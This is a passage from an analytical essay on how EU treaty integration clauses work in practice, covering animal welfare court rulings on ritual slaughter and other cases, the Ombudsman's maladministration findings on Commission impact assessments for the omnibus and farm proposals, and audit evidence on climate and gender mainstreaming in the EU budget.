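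They also objected to the decree because the EU exception would mean little if any government could abolish it. EU lawmakers had included the exception to respect religious freedom, which Article 10 of the Charter guarantees. Advocate General Gerard Hogan agreed with the objection in September 2020 and advised the Court that member states could not ban ritual slaughter without stunning.

The organisations also objected on grounds of equal treatment, asking why a religious minority had to give up its practice for the sake of animals when people who killed for recreation did not. EU law does not require hunters and anglers to stun animals, and the slaughter regulation exempts cultural and sporting events. Many Jews also remember that the Nazi government made stunning compulsory in Germany in 1933, so such laws can seem to question their place in society, whatever the legislature intended.

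In December 2020, the Court of Justice upheld Flanders' right to adopt the decree. *Religious slaughter, pre-stunning and the CJEU* (Cranmer, 2020) reproduces the formal answer, which interprets the slaughter regulation in the light of Article 10 of the Charter and Article 13. The regulation expressly lets member states protect animals more strictly during religious slaughter. The Court accepted that the decree limited religious freedom, so Flanders needed a justification, and Article 13 supplied one by making animal welfare an objective of general interest. The Court then gave governments wide discretion to balance religious freedom and animal welfare, because European countries disagree about ritual slaughter. It described the Charter as "a living instrument" and noted that democratic societies attach growing importance to animal welfare.

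The Court answered the objections by reasoning that the decree affected only one aspect of the rite and that believers could still buy imported meat from animals slaughtered without stunning. It found hunting and fishing too different from slaughter to compare, since stunning the animals first would make these activities meaningless, and it considered the meat produced at cultural and sporting events economically insignificant. The first answer is the weakest, because leaving the rest of the rite unchanged does not help a believer who may not eat the meat. The reliance on imports is also awkward, because it accommodates believers by moving unstunned slaughter elsewhere, which reduces the benefit to animals.

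### The same decree in Strasbourg

The Belgian Constitutional Court upheld the decree in 2021, and the dispute moved to the European Court of Human Rights. This court is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no counterpart to Article 13. In *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium*, Muslim and Jewish organisations and individual believers challenged the Flemish decree and a similar one from Wallonia, the French-speaking region.

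They argued that the decrees prevented them from slaughtering animals as their faith required and made it harder to obtain meat that met its rules. They also argued that the decrees discriminated by treating them worse than hunters and anglers, by treating them the same as people without religious dietary rules despite their different situations, and by treating Jews the same as Muslims despite the two faiths' different rules.

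On 13 February 2024 the judges found no violation. They accepted that the decrees interfered with religious freedom, but held for the first time that protecting animals can fall under "public morals", one of the few aims for which the Convention permits such interference. They reasoned that morals change and now include concern for animals. They gave weight to the scientific consensus behind stunning, the regional parliaments' careful search for a milder alternative, and the Court of Justice's earlier examination. They also found that the applicants had not shown that they could not get meat from elsewhere. On discrimination, the judges held that hunters kill wild animals in different conditions from a slaughterhouse's, and that a difference between Jewish and Muslim dietary rules did not by itself oblige the legislature to treat the two groups differently.

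In 2000 the same court considered a French dispute about licences for kosher slaughter. Wahl recounts that it held religious freedom would be infringed only if a ban on ritual slaughter made it impossible for ultra-orthodox Jews to eat meat that met their rules. The 2024 applicants showed an interference, but the availability of meat from outside the region still counted heavily against them.

The Strasbourg judgment is the closest thing to a test of how much Article 13 helps as a defence, because a court without such a clause reached the same result on the same decree by another route. The test is imperfect, since the Strasbourg judges knew of the Court of Justice's ruling and relied partly on it. Even without Article 13, the Court of Justice could have relied on its own 2008 judgments, which had recognised animal welfare as a legitimate public interest before the article existed. Still,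 the clause probably made its task easier, because the Charter ranks equal to the treaties, and a value that appears in the treaties is easier to set against a Charter right than one that judges have derived from legislation.

### Wind power and city buses

Governments have used the environmental clause as a defence for longer. A German law obliged electricity companies to buy all the renewable power produced in their supply area at fixed minimum prices. It favoured German producers, because a wind farm across the border had no guaranteed buyer. That made the law hard to defend, because under the Court's earlier approach environmental protection could justify a trade barrier only if the rule treated domestic and foreign goods alike, as the Danish bottle rule at least formally did.

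Advocate General Francis Jacobs asked the Court to relax that approach. He relied on the integration clause, which he said was "not merely programmatic" but imposed legal obligations. In *PreussenElektra* (2001) the Court upheld the German law and cited the clause. It also cited the EU's climate commitments, the protection of human, animal and plant life, an electricity directive that let governments give priority to renewable power, and the difficulty of tracing where electricity comes from once it is in the grid. The Court did not explain which of these reasons was decisive, or whether it had given up the older approach.

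Jans considers the clause key to this extension of the environmental defence to openly discriminatory rules. That is a fair reading, and *PreussenElektra* is probably the best example of a clause changing a result, since existing doctrine pointed the other way. But the protection of life and health is a serious alternative explanation, because the treaty lists it among the exceptions that can justify discriminatory measures. The basic environmental defence did not depend on the clause. The Court called environmental protection one of the Community's essential objectives in 1985, two years before the treaty contained any environmental provision.

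In *Concordia Bus* (2002), the city of Helsinki invited bids to run bus routes and gave extra points for vehicles with low nitrogen oxide emissions and low noise. The city's own transport company won the contract. Concordia, a competitor, complained that almost nobody else could offer enough gas-powered buses to earn the points. EU law allowed public buyers to choose the "most economically advantageous" tender, and Concordia took this to exclude criteria that brought the buyer no economic benefit.

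The Court interpreted the purchasing directive in light of the integration clause. It accepted the environmental criteria provided that they related to the subject of the contract, did not give the buyer unlimited freedom of choice, appeared in the tender documents, and complied with the basic principles of EU law, above all non-discrimination. The criteria were not discriminatory merely because few companies could meet them. The Court might well have reached this result from the directive alone, because its list of permitted criteria was open-ended and already included aesthetic qualities, which need not save a buyer money.

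The ruling still had lasting effects, because EU lawmakers wrote environmental criteria into the 2004 purchasing directives. It let cities choose cleaner buses but did not require them to. Lawmakers later added requirements through a 2009 directive, which made public buyers consider the energy use and emissions of vehicles, and a 2019 revision, which set minimum shares of clean vehicles for each member state.

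### A lost dog and other limits

In October 2019 a passenger flew with Iberia from Buenos Aires to Barcelona. Her dog was too large for the cabin and had to go in the hold, but it escaped on the way to the aircraft and nobody found it. She claimed €5,000 for her distress. Iberia accepted responsibility but offered compensation only up to the limit for lost baggage under the Montreal Convention, the international treaty on airline liability. She could have raised that limit by declaring a higher value at check-in and paying a supplement, but she had not. A Madrid court asked the Court of Justice whether a pet counts as baggage.

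In Case C-218/24, decided on 16 October 2025, the Court held that a dog counts as baggage under the Convention, because the Convention covers persons, baggage and cargo, and a dog is not a passenger. The Court acknowledged Article 13 and recognised animal welfare as an objective of general interest. It found that an animal can still be carried as baggage, and treated as baggage when liability is calculated, provided that the airline has full regard to its welfare during the journey.

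The case is a weak test of Article 13. The Convention binds the EU internationally, so the judges had little room to give "baggage" a special European meaning. Higher compensation for a grieving owner would also protect dogs only indirectly, by making airlines more careful. Still, the case shows that recognising animals as sentient does not take them out of the legal categories that lawmakers designed for things.

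A government can also lose when a treaty clause supports its aim. *AGET Iraklis* (2016) concerned a Greek law that let the authorities block mass redundancies. The Court accepted that protecting workers, which Article 9 supports, could justify restricting business, but it rejected the Greek rules because their criteria for blocking redundancies were too vague.

Another limit applies where EU law has already settled a question. Britain had banned veal crates and wanted to stop exporting calves to countries that still used them. In 1998, shortly before the animal welfare protocol took effect, the Court refused to allow this because, as Vomáčka explains, the EU's directive on calves permitted stricter national rules only within a country's own territory. Flanders succeeded where Britain had failed largely because the slaughter regulation expressly left the matter to the member states.

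### Permission without compulsion

Article 13 binds Brussels, the third Belgian region, as much as Flanders, but in June 2022 the Brussels parliament voted down a ban on slaughter without stunning, leaving the practice legal there. Flanders could rely on the clause to defend its ban, but opponents of the practice could not use it to make Brussels adopt one. If anything, Article 13's exception for national laws on religious rites helps both regions, because such a law may either allow or restrict a rite.

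The asymmetry arises because judges defer to whoever made the decision. When a government or the EU restricts something for the sake of a value, the clause confirms that the value is a legitimate reason, and judges leave the balancing largely to the decision-maker. When the EU fails to protect the value, the same deference means a challenger must prove a manifest error. A clause therefore gives decision-makers more reasons to rely on but seldom removes an option. Tobacco is a typical case. In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), the Court cited the health objective in Article 9 when it upheld an EU ban on promotional messages on cigarette packs, but it has never held that the article obliged the EU to impose the ban.

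Courts can partly get around this through interpretation, because a protective reading does bind people who would rather do less. Zuchtvieh-Export had to plan more rests, and the French producer lost its organic label. But in both cases lawmakers had already imposed the obligation, and the Court only decided how far it extended. A clause can even count against a wider reading. Article 10 lists the grounds of discrimination that the EU must aim to combat, and in *FOA* (2014) the Court cited it to support its finding that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination because of obesity.

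The permission these clauses give can also help governments that act mainly for other reasons. During its debt crisis, Greece moved older public employees into a "labour reserve" shortly before retirement, as part of the wage cuts it had promised its creditors. According to Psychogiopoulou, the Court ruled in 2021 that saving money could not justify treating people differently because of their age. But it accepted that the scheme also prevented dismissals, and it cited Article 9 on the importance of high employment. The workers who lost out could fairly have replied that Article 9 also requires attention to adequate social protection.

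### How much do the clauses add?

Jans is less sceptical than the title of his article suggests. He thinks courts must interpret EU law in the light of environmental aims even outside environmental policy. He credits this "guidance function" with extending the precautionary principle, which allows action before the science is certain, to fields such as public health. His doubts about priorities and the growing number of clauses apply here too, because a court could cite another clause to support the opposite result.

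Psychogiopoulou finds that the Court has used the clauses only moderately, but attributes a decisive role to them in interpretation. The judgments on animals give this second claim some support, but not enough to show that the role is decisive. In *Zuchtvieh-Export*, the organic label case and the Flemish case, the Court rejected its Advocate General's advice and chose the result that protected animals more. A clause that tips close cases would produce this pattern. But each Advocate General had the same Article 13 to consider, and three cases are too few to separate its influence from that of regulations whose stated purpose was already to protect animals. Her claim that the clauses help defend restrictions is stronger, since a restriction needs a legitimate aim and the clauses provide one that nobody can dispute.

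Two 2003 studies that Jans cites suggest that much depends on the people who receive this permission. Hans Vedder found that officials were applying environmental integration in parts of EU competition law. Nele Dhondt found many failures to integrate the environment in agriculture, transport and energy, although the same clause applied there.

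## Does the European Commission carry out the assessments the duties call for?

Because judges leave most of the balancing to lawmakers, the effect of the treaty clauses depends heavily on how the European Commission prepares its proposals. The Commission has a detailed procedure for studying the effects of its proposals, and environmental effects are a standard part of it. But it can skip most of the steps when it considers a proposal urgent. It did so in 2024 for a law that relaxed environmental rules on farms, and in 2025 for a proposal to cut companies' sustainability duties.

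### From plan to proposal

For the earlier imaginary regulation that lets hauliers drive calves for longer without a rest, the department in charge would normally begin with a call for evidence, a short notice inviting comments on its plans. It would then write an impact assessment if the regulation was likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects and the Commission had a real choice between options. The assessment might compare the present limit, longer journeys for all calves, and longer journeys only in lorries with more space.

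The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a quality-control body within the Commission, reviews the impact assessment and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with reservations, or negative. Other departments then comment on the draft law in an inter-service consultation, where officials responsible for the environment or for animals can object to it. Finally, the commissioners adopt the proposal and send it to the Parliament and the Council, with an explanatory memorandum giving their reasons.

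| Step | Normal requirement | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | At least 12 weeks online, if the proposal needs an impact assessment | The EU treaties require broad consultation; the Commission's guidelines set the length |
| Impact assessment | Significant effects and a choice of options | A 2016 agreement between the Commission, Parliament and Council; details in the guidelines |
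| Scrutiny Board review | An opinion on the impact assessment | The Commission's internal rules |
| Inter-service consultation | Ten working days, or 48 hours if urgent | The Commission's Rules of Procedure |
| Climate consistency assessment | Every draft measure and legislative proposal | Article 6(4) of the European Climate Law |

The Commission calls its guidelines and the accompanying toolbox its Better Regulation rules. In a 2025 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of maladministration by EU institutions, the Commission stressed that the guidelines are internal instructions to staff and not legally binding. But according to the Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), the Court of Justice has held that an authority that publishes rules for its own conduct limits its discretion and needs good reasons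 to depart from them. The Better Regulation rules allow exceptions for "political urgency", a term they do not define.

### Where the environment and animals come in

The 2016 agreement lists environmental effects alongside economic and social ones, so a proposal that would significantly harm the environment should have an impact assessment for that reason alone. The list does not include animals, so the calves' suffering could itself trigger an assessment only if officials treated it as an environmental or social effect.

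De Witte observes that the integration clauses appear more often in policy papers and impact assessments than in legislation. That fits this procedure, because officials compare options in the assessment and the law mostly records the choice.

If the clauses have most of their influence in impact assessments, they lose that influence when the Commission does not write one. In its policy brief *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), the Brussels think tank Bruegel judged the EU's better regulation framework solid but undermined by gaps in coverage and quality. The constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2026) describes how the Commission adopted its 2025 "omnibus" packages, each of which amends several laws at once, without standard impact assessments or public consultation. The packages covered sustainability, environmental protection, food safety and digital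 rights, and one of them amended the AI Act in 2026.

The Parliament and the Council assess less than the Commission does, although the clauses bind them too. In the 2016 agreement, they undertook to assess their own substantial amendments when they considered it appropriate. According to the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Parliament no longer does this and the Council never has. The Council has repeatedly promised to take full account of the Commission's assessments, but these cannot cover changes that ministers make later. If ministers added the longer calf journeys during negotiations, quite possibly nobody would assess the effects.

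### A precise duty: Article 6(4) of the European Climate Law

The European Climate Law, a 2021 regulation, commits the EU to net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Article 6(4) requires the Commission to assess whether each draft measure or legislative proposal, including budgetary ones, is consistent with that target and with the EU's targets for 2030 and 2040. The Commission must make this assessment before adoption, include it in any accompanying impact assessment, and publish the result at the time of adoption.

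Article 6(4) is still a duty to consider, because the Commission may propose a law that fails the comparison. It is much more exact than Article 11 of the treaty, though, since it specifies who must assess, against which targets and by when. An outsider can therefore look for the result on the day of adoption.

The article is less clear about proposals that have no impact assessment. The Commission argued that it could then choose the form of the climate assessment, and pointed to the Dutch text, which refers to a possible impact assessment. The Ombudsman agreed that the article names no other document for the climate assessment, but she read it as requiring the Commission to carry out the assessment and publish the result whether or not an impact assessment exists. Her reading is better because otherwise the less officials had studied a proposal, the less the public would learn about its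 climate effects.

### Two proposals without impact assessments

In early 2024 farmers in many member states protested, sometimes violently, against EU rules they considered too burdensome. On 15 March the Commission proposed giving farmers more flexibility over environmental conditions in the Common Agricultural Policy, the EU's system of farm support. It wrote no impact assessment and held no public consultation. It deliberately consulted only the four main farming organisations, reasoning that only farmers were "directly concerned" and that it already knew broadly what environmental groups thought.

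The Parliament and the Council adopted the law in May. When the Commission skips a required impact assessment, its guidelines call for an analytical document within three months, setting out the evidence and cost estimates. The document for this law appeared more than nine months after the proposal and seven months after the law's adoption. Two environmental groups, ClientEarth and BirdLife Europe and Central Asia, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2024.

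On 26 February 2025 the Commission adopted its first omnibus package, Omnibus I. It proposed to amend one directive that makes companies report on sustainability and another that makes them identify and address harm to human rights and the environment. Only companies with more than 1,000 employees would still have to report, which would exempt 75–82% of those covered. Companies would mainly have to check their direct business partners, and would monitor them every five years instead of every year. A separate proposal, "stop-the-clock", postponed the deadlines in both directives.

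The inter-service consultation on the package lasted less than 24 hours, from Friday evening to Saturday evening. Eight organisations, including ClientEarth and Friends of the Earth Europe, complained in April, the month the postponement became law.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examined both complaints together with a third about proposals against migrant smuggling, and asked to see the Commission's files. For the omnibus package, the Commission produced an email in which a senior official, without giving a reason, instructed departments to prepare a staff working document, which the departments understood to mean an analytical document instead of an impact assessment. For the farm and smuggling proposals, the Commission had no written record of the decision and argued that political approval of later steps implied it. The Commission also produced no clear internal record showing that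 it had assessed the climate consistency of the farm or omnibus proposal before adopting it.

### The Commission's defence

The Commission maintained that it had made both climate assessments. It had concluded that the farm proposal would have minimal consequences for emissions, and the late analytical document explained why. For the omnibus package, it relied on a calculation of how many companies would still report at different size thresholds. The threshold it chose would leave about 7,700 to 13,700 companies reporting, which accounted for 90% of the turnover of all companies previously covered. The Commission inferred that the companies with the largest sustainability footprint would still have to report.

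The Commission also defended its proposed change to the rules on companies' climate transition plans. The proposal replaced a duty to put such a plan into effect with a duty to include "implementing actions" in it. The Commission considered the practical effect the same, because both versions required companies to make an effort rather than achieve a result.

The argument about transition plans at least concerns the climate, though a company can list actions in a plan without taking them. The calculation mainly measures how many companies the proposal would relieve, and turnover only roughly indicates emissions. The Ombudsman found no sign that the Commission had made the calculation as part of a climate assessment.

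To show urgency, the Commission cited the 2024 Draghi report on European competitiveness, according to which more than 60% of EU companies saw regulation as an obstacle to investment. It argued that a matter can be urgent without a sudden event. Legal deadlines were also approaching. More companies had to start reporting in 2026, and member states had to write the due diligence directive into national law by July of that year.

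Postponing the deadlines separately would have given the Commission time for an impact assessment, which weakens this case. The Commission replied that postponement alone would have prolonged companies' uncertainty, and that lawmakers would have found it harder to agree on without knowing what would follow. That may be good political judgement, but the postponement took effect in April 2025, and the Parliament did not settle its negotiating position on the rest until November. The Commission could probably have completed at least a shortened assessment between those dates.

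The farm proposal was more plausibly urgent, given the unrest and how quickly lawmakers adopted it. But urgency does not explain why the Commission consulted four farming organisations and no environmental ones in the same period.

The Commission's rules let its Secretariat-General shorten the usual 48-hour consultation for urgent files. The departments had worked together on the text from the start, and in the weekend consultation they met on the Saturday morning and all commented before the deadline.

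### Maladministration, and laws that went ahead

On 25 November 2025 the European Ombudsman found that the shortcomings in the three cases, taken together, amounted to maladministration. She accepted that the Commission must sometimes act quickly and needs discretion to decide when, but found that it had interpreted urgency so broadly that its leaders could call almost anything urgent. She pointed out that the Commission had called simplification a "priority", which is not the same as an emergency. She also found that the weekend consultation had excessively limited the departments' chance to give meaningful input.

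She criticised the Commission under Article 6(4) for lacking clear records of its climate assessments and failing to publish their results clearly. She did not conclude that officials had never considered the climate, and she left the Parliament and the Council to judge the quality of the evidence.

Article 6(4) allowed her to criticise the Commission without deciding how much weight the climate deserved, because she could ask for a record with a particular content and date. The Commission could not produce a clear one. The treaty's environmental clause applied to the same proposals, but her findings do not rely on it. Animals have no equivalent of Article 6(4), and the inquiry did not ask whether anyone had considered them, although the farm regulation also amended rules on animal welfare schemes and Article 13 expressly covers agriculture.

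A precise duty is also narrow. A change to farming rules might barely affect emissions but still damage soil or reduce bird numbers, and a climate assessment could correctly report the small effect on emissions while omitting the harm to soil and birds.

The finding came too late to influence the farm law, which was already eighteen months old. The Good Lobby (2025), a campaign group that had supported the complaints, welcomed the decision but acknowledged that it was only advisory and could not stop the omnibus proposal. By October 2026 the proposal had become law and amended both directives, according to *By invitation only*, a report from the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026). The Ombudsman, unlike an American court, cannot set aside a decision because it rests on an inadequate environmental study.

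Nobody can tell whether proper assessments would have changed either proposal. The Parliament and the Council could have insisted on more evidence before passing the farm proposal, but they passed it without substantial changes. The Parliament commissioned substitute impact assessments of the smuggling proposals.

### New rules for urgent proposals

In February 2026 the Commission replied that it had objective reasons for acting urgently and had carried out the climate assessments. But it promised to record and justify future exceptions, to explain any inter-service consultation shorter than 48 hours, and to report climate assessments in analytical documents and explanatory memoranda.

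Its April communication turned some of this into policy, with immediate effect. The Commission will judge urgency by whether a crisis exists or is anticipated, the consequences of delay, legal deadlines, and "political context creating a need for urgent action". Where feasible, even urgent proposals with significant effects will have an impact assessment, which the Regulatory Scrutiny Board will review. In exceptional cases the commissioner responsible for Better Regulation may waive these steps, but officials must then publish an analytical document within three months. It must cover the problem, the chosen approach and the key effects, including costs, benefits and a climate consistency assessment.

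The climate is the only environmental concern on this minimum list, and animal welfare is missing. The climate's inclusion is probably the clearest effect of Article 6(4), since the Ombudsman could press for a specific legal duty to be met and the Commission could add it to the list.

The communication could also make ordinary assessments narrower. The Commission wants to write more of them but focus each on a "matrix of key impacts" that officials draw up at the start. The complainants feared that officials would then consider fewer environmental, health, social and fundamental rights effects. If officials leave an effect on animals out of the matrix, they may never weigh it.

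The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the three cases on 23 June. The Ombudsman welcomed the Commission's constructive tone but found its commitments too general. She thought the term "political context" was too vague to prevent urgent law-making from becoming the norm. The Commission's promise to record exceptions seemed to cover only requests from departments, but in her cases the instruction had come from above. She also doubted that publishing evidence within three months was soon enough for a law that might pass within two months.

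In *Codifying Better Regulation*, the legal scholar Alemanno (2026) argues that omnibus laws need stricter procedural safeguards than ordinary ones. He would let the Commission bundle only measures with a substantive connection, and would separate technical simplifications from reversals of policy. Under his approach, the Commission could still have changed a reporting deadline quickly, but it could not have bundled that change with a cut in the number of companies covered.

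The Better Regulation rules themselves took longer to revise. In August 2026 the European Commission's *Better regulation* page still listed the guidelines of November 2021 and a toolbox of December 2025. In September the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, debated the plans with Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible, and called for stronger evidence and clearer safeguards, according to its *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026). A month later Kergueno and colleagues reported that the revision let a single commissioner decide on exemptions from consultation and did not require targeted consultations to be balanced.

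The Commission appears to have finished the revision since then. On 8 December Penfrat (2026) shared ClientEarth's criticism that a new Better Regulation handbook "weakens scrutiny" and favours big companies. The Ombudsman has said she will judge the revised rules by how the Commission applies them to new proposals.

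## What has mainstreaming achieved for the environment and gender equality?

Mainstreaming has changed many policy documents but far fewer policies in practice, and researchers can rarely show what would have happened without it. The evidence comes mainly from three systematic reviews, which gather published studies by fixed search rules, and from two audits of the EU budget. Most of it concerns mainstreaming in general, and a treaty clause is only one way to bring that about.

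### What the reviews counted

*Mainstreaming climate adaptation* (Runhaar, Wilk and colleagues, 2017) reviewed efforts to build protection against climate change into fields such as farming, water management and urban planning. It covered 140 cases, about half of them in Europe, drawn from 87 journal papers published up to the end of 2016. Nearly all the cases (98%) had outputs, such as a goal in a city plan, a reporting requirement or a joint working group, but concrete measures, such as an embankment or an early warning system, had been carried out in only 51%.

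Runhaar and colleagues count these measures as outcomes, although they did not check whether, for example, an embankment led to fewer flooded homes. The share of cases with a known effect on problems such as flooding is probably well below 51%. In every group of countries, the original researchers rated few of the measures as fully effective and many as partly effective, which suggests that pilot projects seldom became normal practice.

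Runhaar, Wilk and colleagues, in *Policy Integration*, later applied a similar method to environmental concerns of every kind. From 154 articles, they kept the 70 with relevant evidence and identified 97 cases, most often in energy, transport and farming. Again 97% had outputs, but only 21 cases had led to concrete measures or effects. In 31 of the other cases, however, the original researchers seem not to have examined what happened after the policy was in place. Excluding those 31, about a third of cases led to concrete measures or effects.

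They also rated how far each policy had integrated environmental aims, on a three-level scale. Coordination means that a policy field avoids contradicting environmental aims or compensates for the harm it does. Harmonisation puts environmental aims on equal terms with the field's own, and prioritisation puts them first. Of the 94 cases with outputs, 38 did not reach coordination, 34 reached it, 12 reached harmonisation and one reached prioritisation. The remaining nine had too little information to rate.

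Runhaar and colleagues argue that the shortage of high scores is not in itself a failure, because considering the environment does not mean always putting it first. The 38 lowest-scoring cases are harder to excuse, because governments had put environmental aims on paper but had neither removed the contradictions with their other policies nor compensated for the harm.

In *Holy Grail or inflated expectations?*, Candel (2017) reviewed 18 evaluations of a more ambitious approach, in which a government adopts one strategy that commits several departments to a shared goal such as food security or cleaner transport. According to 10 of them, the strategy failed; six were mixed and two were largely positive. The British government never implemented its 1998 white paper on integrated transport. Sweden wrote strong environmental aims into its national waste policy, but local authorities hardly used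 them in their planning, and the country built many waste incinerators.

Candel has little trust in these verdicts because nine of the publications do not describe their methods and eight more describe them only briefly. He cites a 2010 review of environmental policy integration by the political scientists Andrew Jordan and Andrea Lenschow to support the point that scholars and officials widely assume, without strong evidence, that integration improves results. Jordan and Lenschow also reported that many environmentalists think "principles are only principles and process is only process", and that what counts is the effect on the environment.

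### Which tools reached the ground

Runhaar and colleagues' environmental review also recorded which tools governments had used. The table shows how often cases with outputs went on to produce concrete measures or effects, with shares calculated from the review's counts.

| Tool | Cases with outputs | Of these, with measures or effects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and procedure, such as reporting duties and checklists | 24 | 10 | 42% |
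| Voluntary initiatives, such as farmers' own schemes | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| Organisational structures and resources | 47 | 14 | 30% |
| Economic incentives, such as subsidies | 25 | 6 | 24% |
| Information and guidance | 47 | 11 | 23% |
| Constitutional and legal provisions | 46 | 8 | 17% |
| Top-down regulation | 64 | 10 | 16% |

An integration clause is one of the constitutional and legal provisions, which come near the bottom of the comparison. The comparison is rough, because most cases combined several tools and the numbers are small. Governments that set up checklists and reporting may also have cared more about the environment to begin with. A treaty clause covers every EU policy field at once, so it will be present in nearly every European failure as well as the successes.

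Runhaar and colleagues conclude that legal provisions help more in the early stages, when officials write environmental aims into a policy, than when officials carry it out. This conflicts with their adaptation review, where they expected stricter national or international requirements to give planners an important push. They suggest that the effect of legal provisions may depend on the value being promoted. Another explanation is that in the adaptation review they inferred the benefit of pressure from above largely from its absence. Support or direction from higher levels appeared in only 37% of the cases, the lowest share of any approach they analysed.

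### The Commission's first attempts

The European Commission reported in 1995 that the EU's first measures to integrate environmental considerations into other policies had had limited impact. In 1993, six years after the environmental clause entered the treaty, the Commission had set up an integration unit in its environment department and asked every other department to name a contact person. It also planned to mark legislative proposals that needed an environmental appraisal with a green star, but the other departments made little use of it. According to IEEP, the Commission's own review of its environmental programme in 1994 found "a lack of willingness to adequately integrate" environmental considerations into other policies.

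The wording of the clause was part of the trouble. The phrase "other Community policies" left room to argue that some policies were exempt, and the text did not make clear whether the Community or the member states had to act. The Amsterdam Treaty removed the doubt about which policies were covered, but a clearer clause could not make the departments more willing to apply it.

Threats to withhold money had more effect. When the European Parliament debated the 1996 budget, its environment committee proposed freezing half of the funds for poorer regions unless the Commission published a code of conduct with environmental appraisals for every programme and project. The Commission responded with a ten-point plan and a promise to appraise all projects above 50 million ecus (the euro's predecessor), and the Parliament dropped the threat. In 2000 the Commission threatened to withhold regional funds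 from governments that did not comply with EU nature law. According to IEEP, such coordination between departments led to more concerted enforcement of that law.

This is one of the clearer cases of constraint in the EU's record, because the Commission gave way to a specific threat. The clause may have given the Parliament an argument, but the threat depended on the Parliament's power over the budget. Officials in the Commission's environment department also worked closely with the Parliament's committees, so the environment had committed advocates in both institutions.

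### €216 billion for the climate

The EU promised to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and in 2021 the Commission reported that it had spent €216 billion, or 20.1%. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, estimated in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) that the Commission had overstated this spending by at least €72 billion and that the climate share was about 13%.

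The Commission classifies climate spending by its expected contribution, without measuring its actual effect. Spending with a significant expected contribution counts in full, spending with a moderate one counts at 40%, and the rest counts as zero.

Suppose the EU contributes €100 million to modernising a railway line. If the money comes from the Connecting Europe Facility, a fund for cross-border infrastructure, the Commission counts all €100 million as climate spending. If it comes from the funds for poorer regions, the Commission counts only €40 million, though the work is much the same and saves the same emissions. The auditors applied the lower rate to the €15.3 billion of rail spending that the Commission had reported under the Connecting Europe Facility. That gave about €6.1 billion, so they treated the other €9.2 billion as a likely overstatement.

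Even €40 million would not measure the railway line's effect on the climate. Building railways releases greenhouse gases, and a line may take from five years to several decades to make up for them. If delays meant that the project used only €60 million, the figures would still include the unspent money, because the Commission generally reports planned or committed sums. The Commission also applied the 100% rate from the next budget period's rules retroactively. This and similar changes for energy projects raised the fund's climate total from €11 billion to €21 billion without any change to the projects.

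The Commission does not subtract harmful spending from its total for climate spending. France, by contrast, also marks spending that harms the environment, which came to 1.7% of the national budget in its 2020 report. The Commission counted 40% of its support for basic services and village renewal in rural areas as climate spending, but of 17 such projects that the auditors sampled, ten concerned local roads and two had a link to the climate.

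Farm policy accounted for more than 80% of the overstatement. Farmers who receive EU income support can lose part of the money if they break rules on matters such as soil cover and erosion. The Commission took 20% of the basic payments as a stand-in for this penalty and counted 40% of that part as climate spending, the rate for a moderate contribution to the climate. A €10,000 payment to a farmer therefore counted as €800 of climate spending. Across the EU, the total came to €17.5 billion.

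The auditors considered the real contribution negligible. Actual penalties were well below 20%, many farmers received only a warning, and small farms faced no penalty. Governments could also write the rules to match what farmers already did. The €800 therefore counts as climate spending even if the farmer changes nothing.

The auditors were lenient in one respect, leaving €28 billion of "greening" payments in the total because the law behind the payments names the climate among its aims. But studies had found that these payments changed farming practices on only 2–5% of farmland. A tag based on a programme's purpose can be correct under the rules even if the programme does very little.

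The Commission defends the method as easy to apply, with little paperwork. That is reasonable for a rough guide to where money goes, and the target may have steered some of the remaining €144 billion towards the climate. But we cannot tell from the figures how much of that sum governments would have spent anyway. EU greenhouse gas emissions were 24% below their 1990 level by 2019, which beat the 2020 target, but the EU also had a carbon market and binding national targets for sectors outside it. Farm emissions had not fallen since 2010, although farming accounted for half of the reported climate spending.

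The Commission has followed the auditors' advice only in part. After a 2016 audit, it declined to set up a common system for monitoring what climate projects achieved, because of the burden on member states. It later agreed to correct its rates for rural development only in part, arguing that the method had to stay stable until the budget period ended. For 2021–2027 the EU raised the target to 30% and adjusted some of the rates, but the auditors found that most of the problems remained. They asked the Commission to back its farm figures with scientific evidence, report harmful spending and show what climate spending contributes to the EU's climate and energy goals, with deadlines between June 2025 and June 2026.

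### One gender clause, very different results

The European Court of Auditors' *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021) examined how far the Commission had built equality between women and men, the aim of Article 8 TFEU, into the budget from 2014 onwards. It looked closely at five funding programmes that made up 66% of the budget and concluded that the Commission had not yet met its commitment. Of 129 impact assessments that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed in 2017 and 2018, six mentioned gender equality. Four of the 58 spending programmes had an explicit objective to promote it.

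Direct payments to farmers were the largest gap. They made up most of a fund worth more than €300 billion over the period, but the Commission did not know how the money was divided between women and men. In Sweden, which did have figures, women made up 16% of applicants in 2019 and received 7% of the support. Payments depend on land and women tend to run smaller farms, so this does not prove discrimination. But the Commission had not done a gender analysis, which would examine whether a neutral rule affects women and men unequally and whether another design would reduce the difference.

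Regional and national governments could do little about this. Andalusia, in southern Spain, examines most of its regional budget for effects on women and men, but leaves out direct payments because EU rules do not let it adjust them. Mainstreaming in one government can fail if another has already made the decision.

The regional, social and rural funds looked quite different. Their common regulation required the Commission and the member states to consider gender equality when preparing, carrying out, monitoring and evaluating every programme. All 12 programmes that the auditors examined in Spain and Romania contained a gender analysis. In one Spanish programme, outside experts scored how well urban projects had considered gender, and the score counted in the selection. Romania gave extra points to applicants for certain job and training projects if they included measures against sex discrimination.

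Article 8 applied equally to the farm payments and to these funds, so the clause cannot explain the difference. The auditors attribute it to the detailed legal requirements. The programmes for roads, towns and rural areas also had gender analyses, and the Swedish figures suggest that gender matters in farming, so the difference is probably not just that gender is more relevant to job training than to farm subsidies. However, the auditors chose two countries partly for their experience in testing gender budgeting methods, so other countries may have done less.

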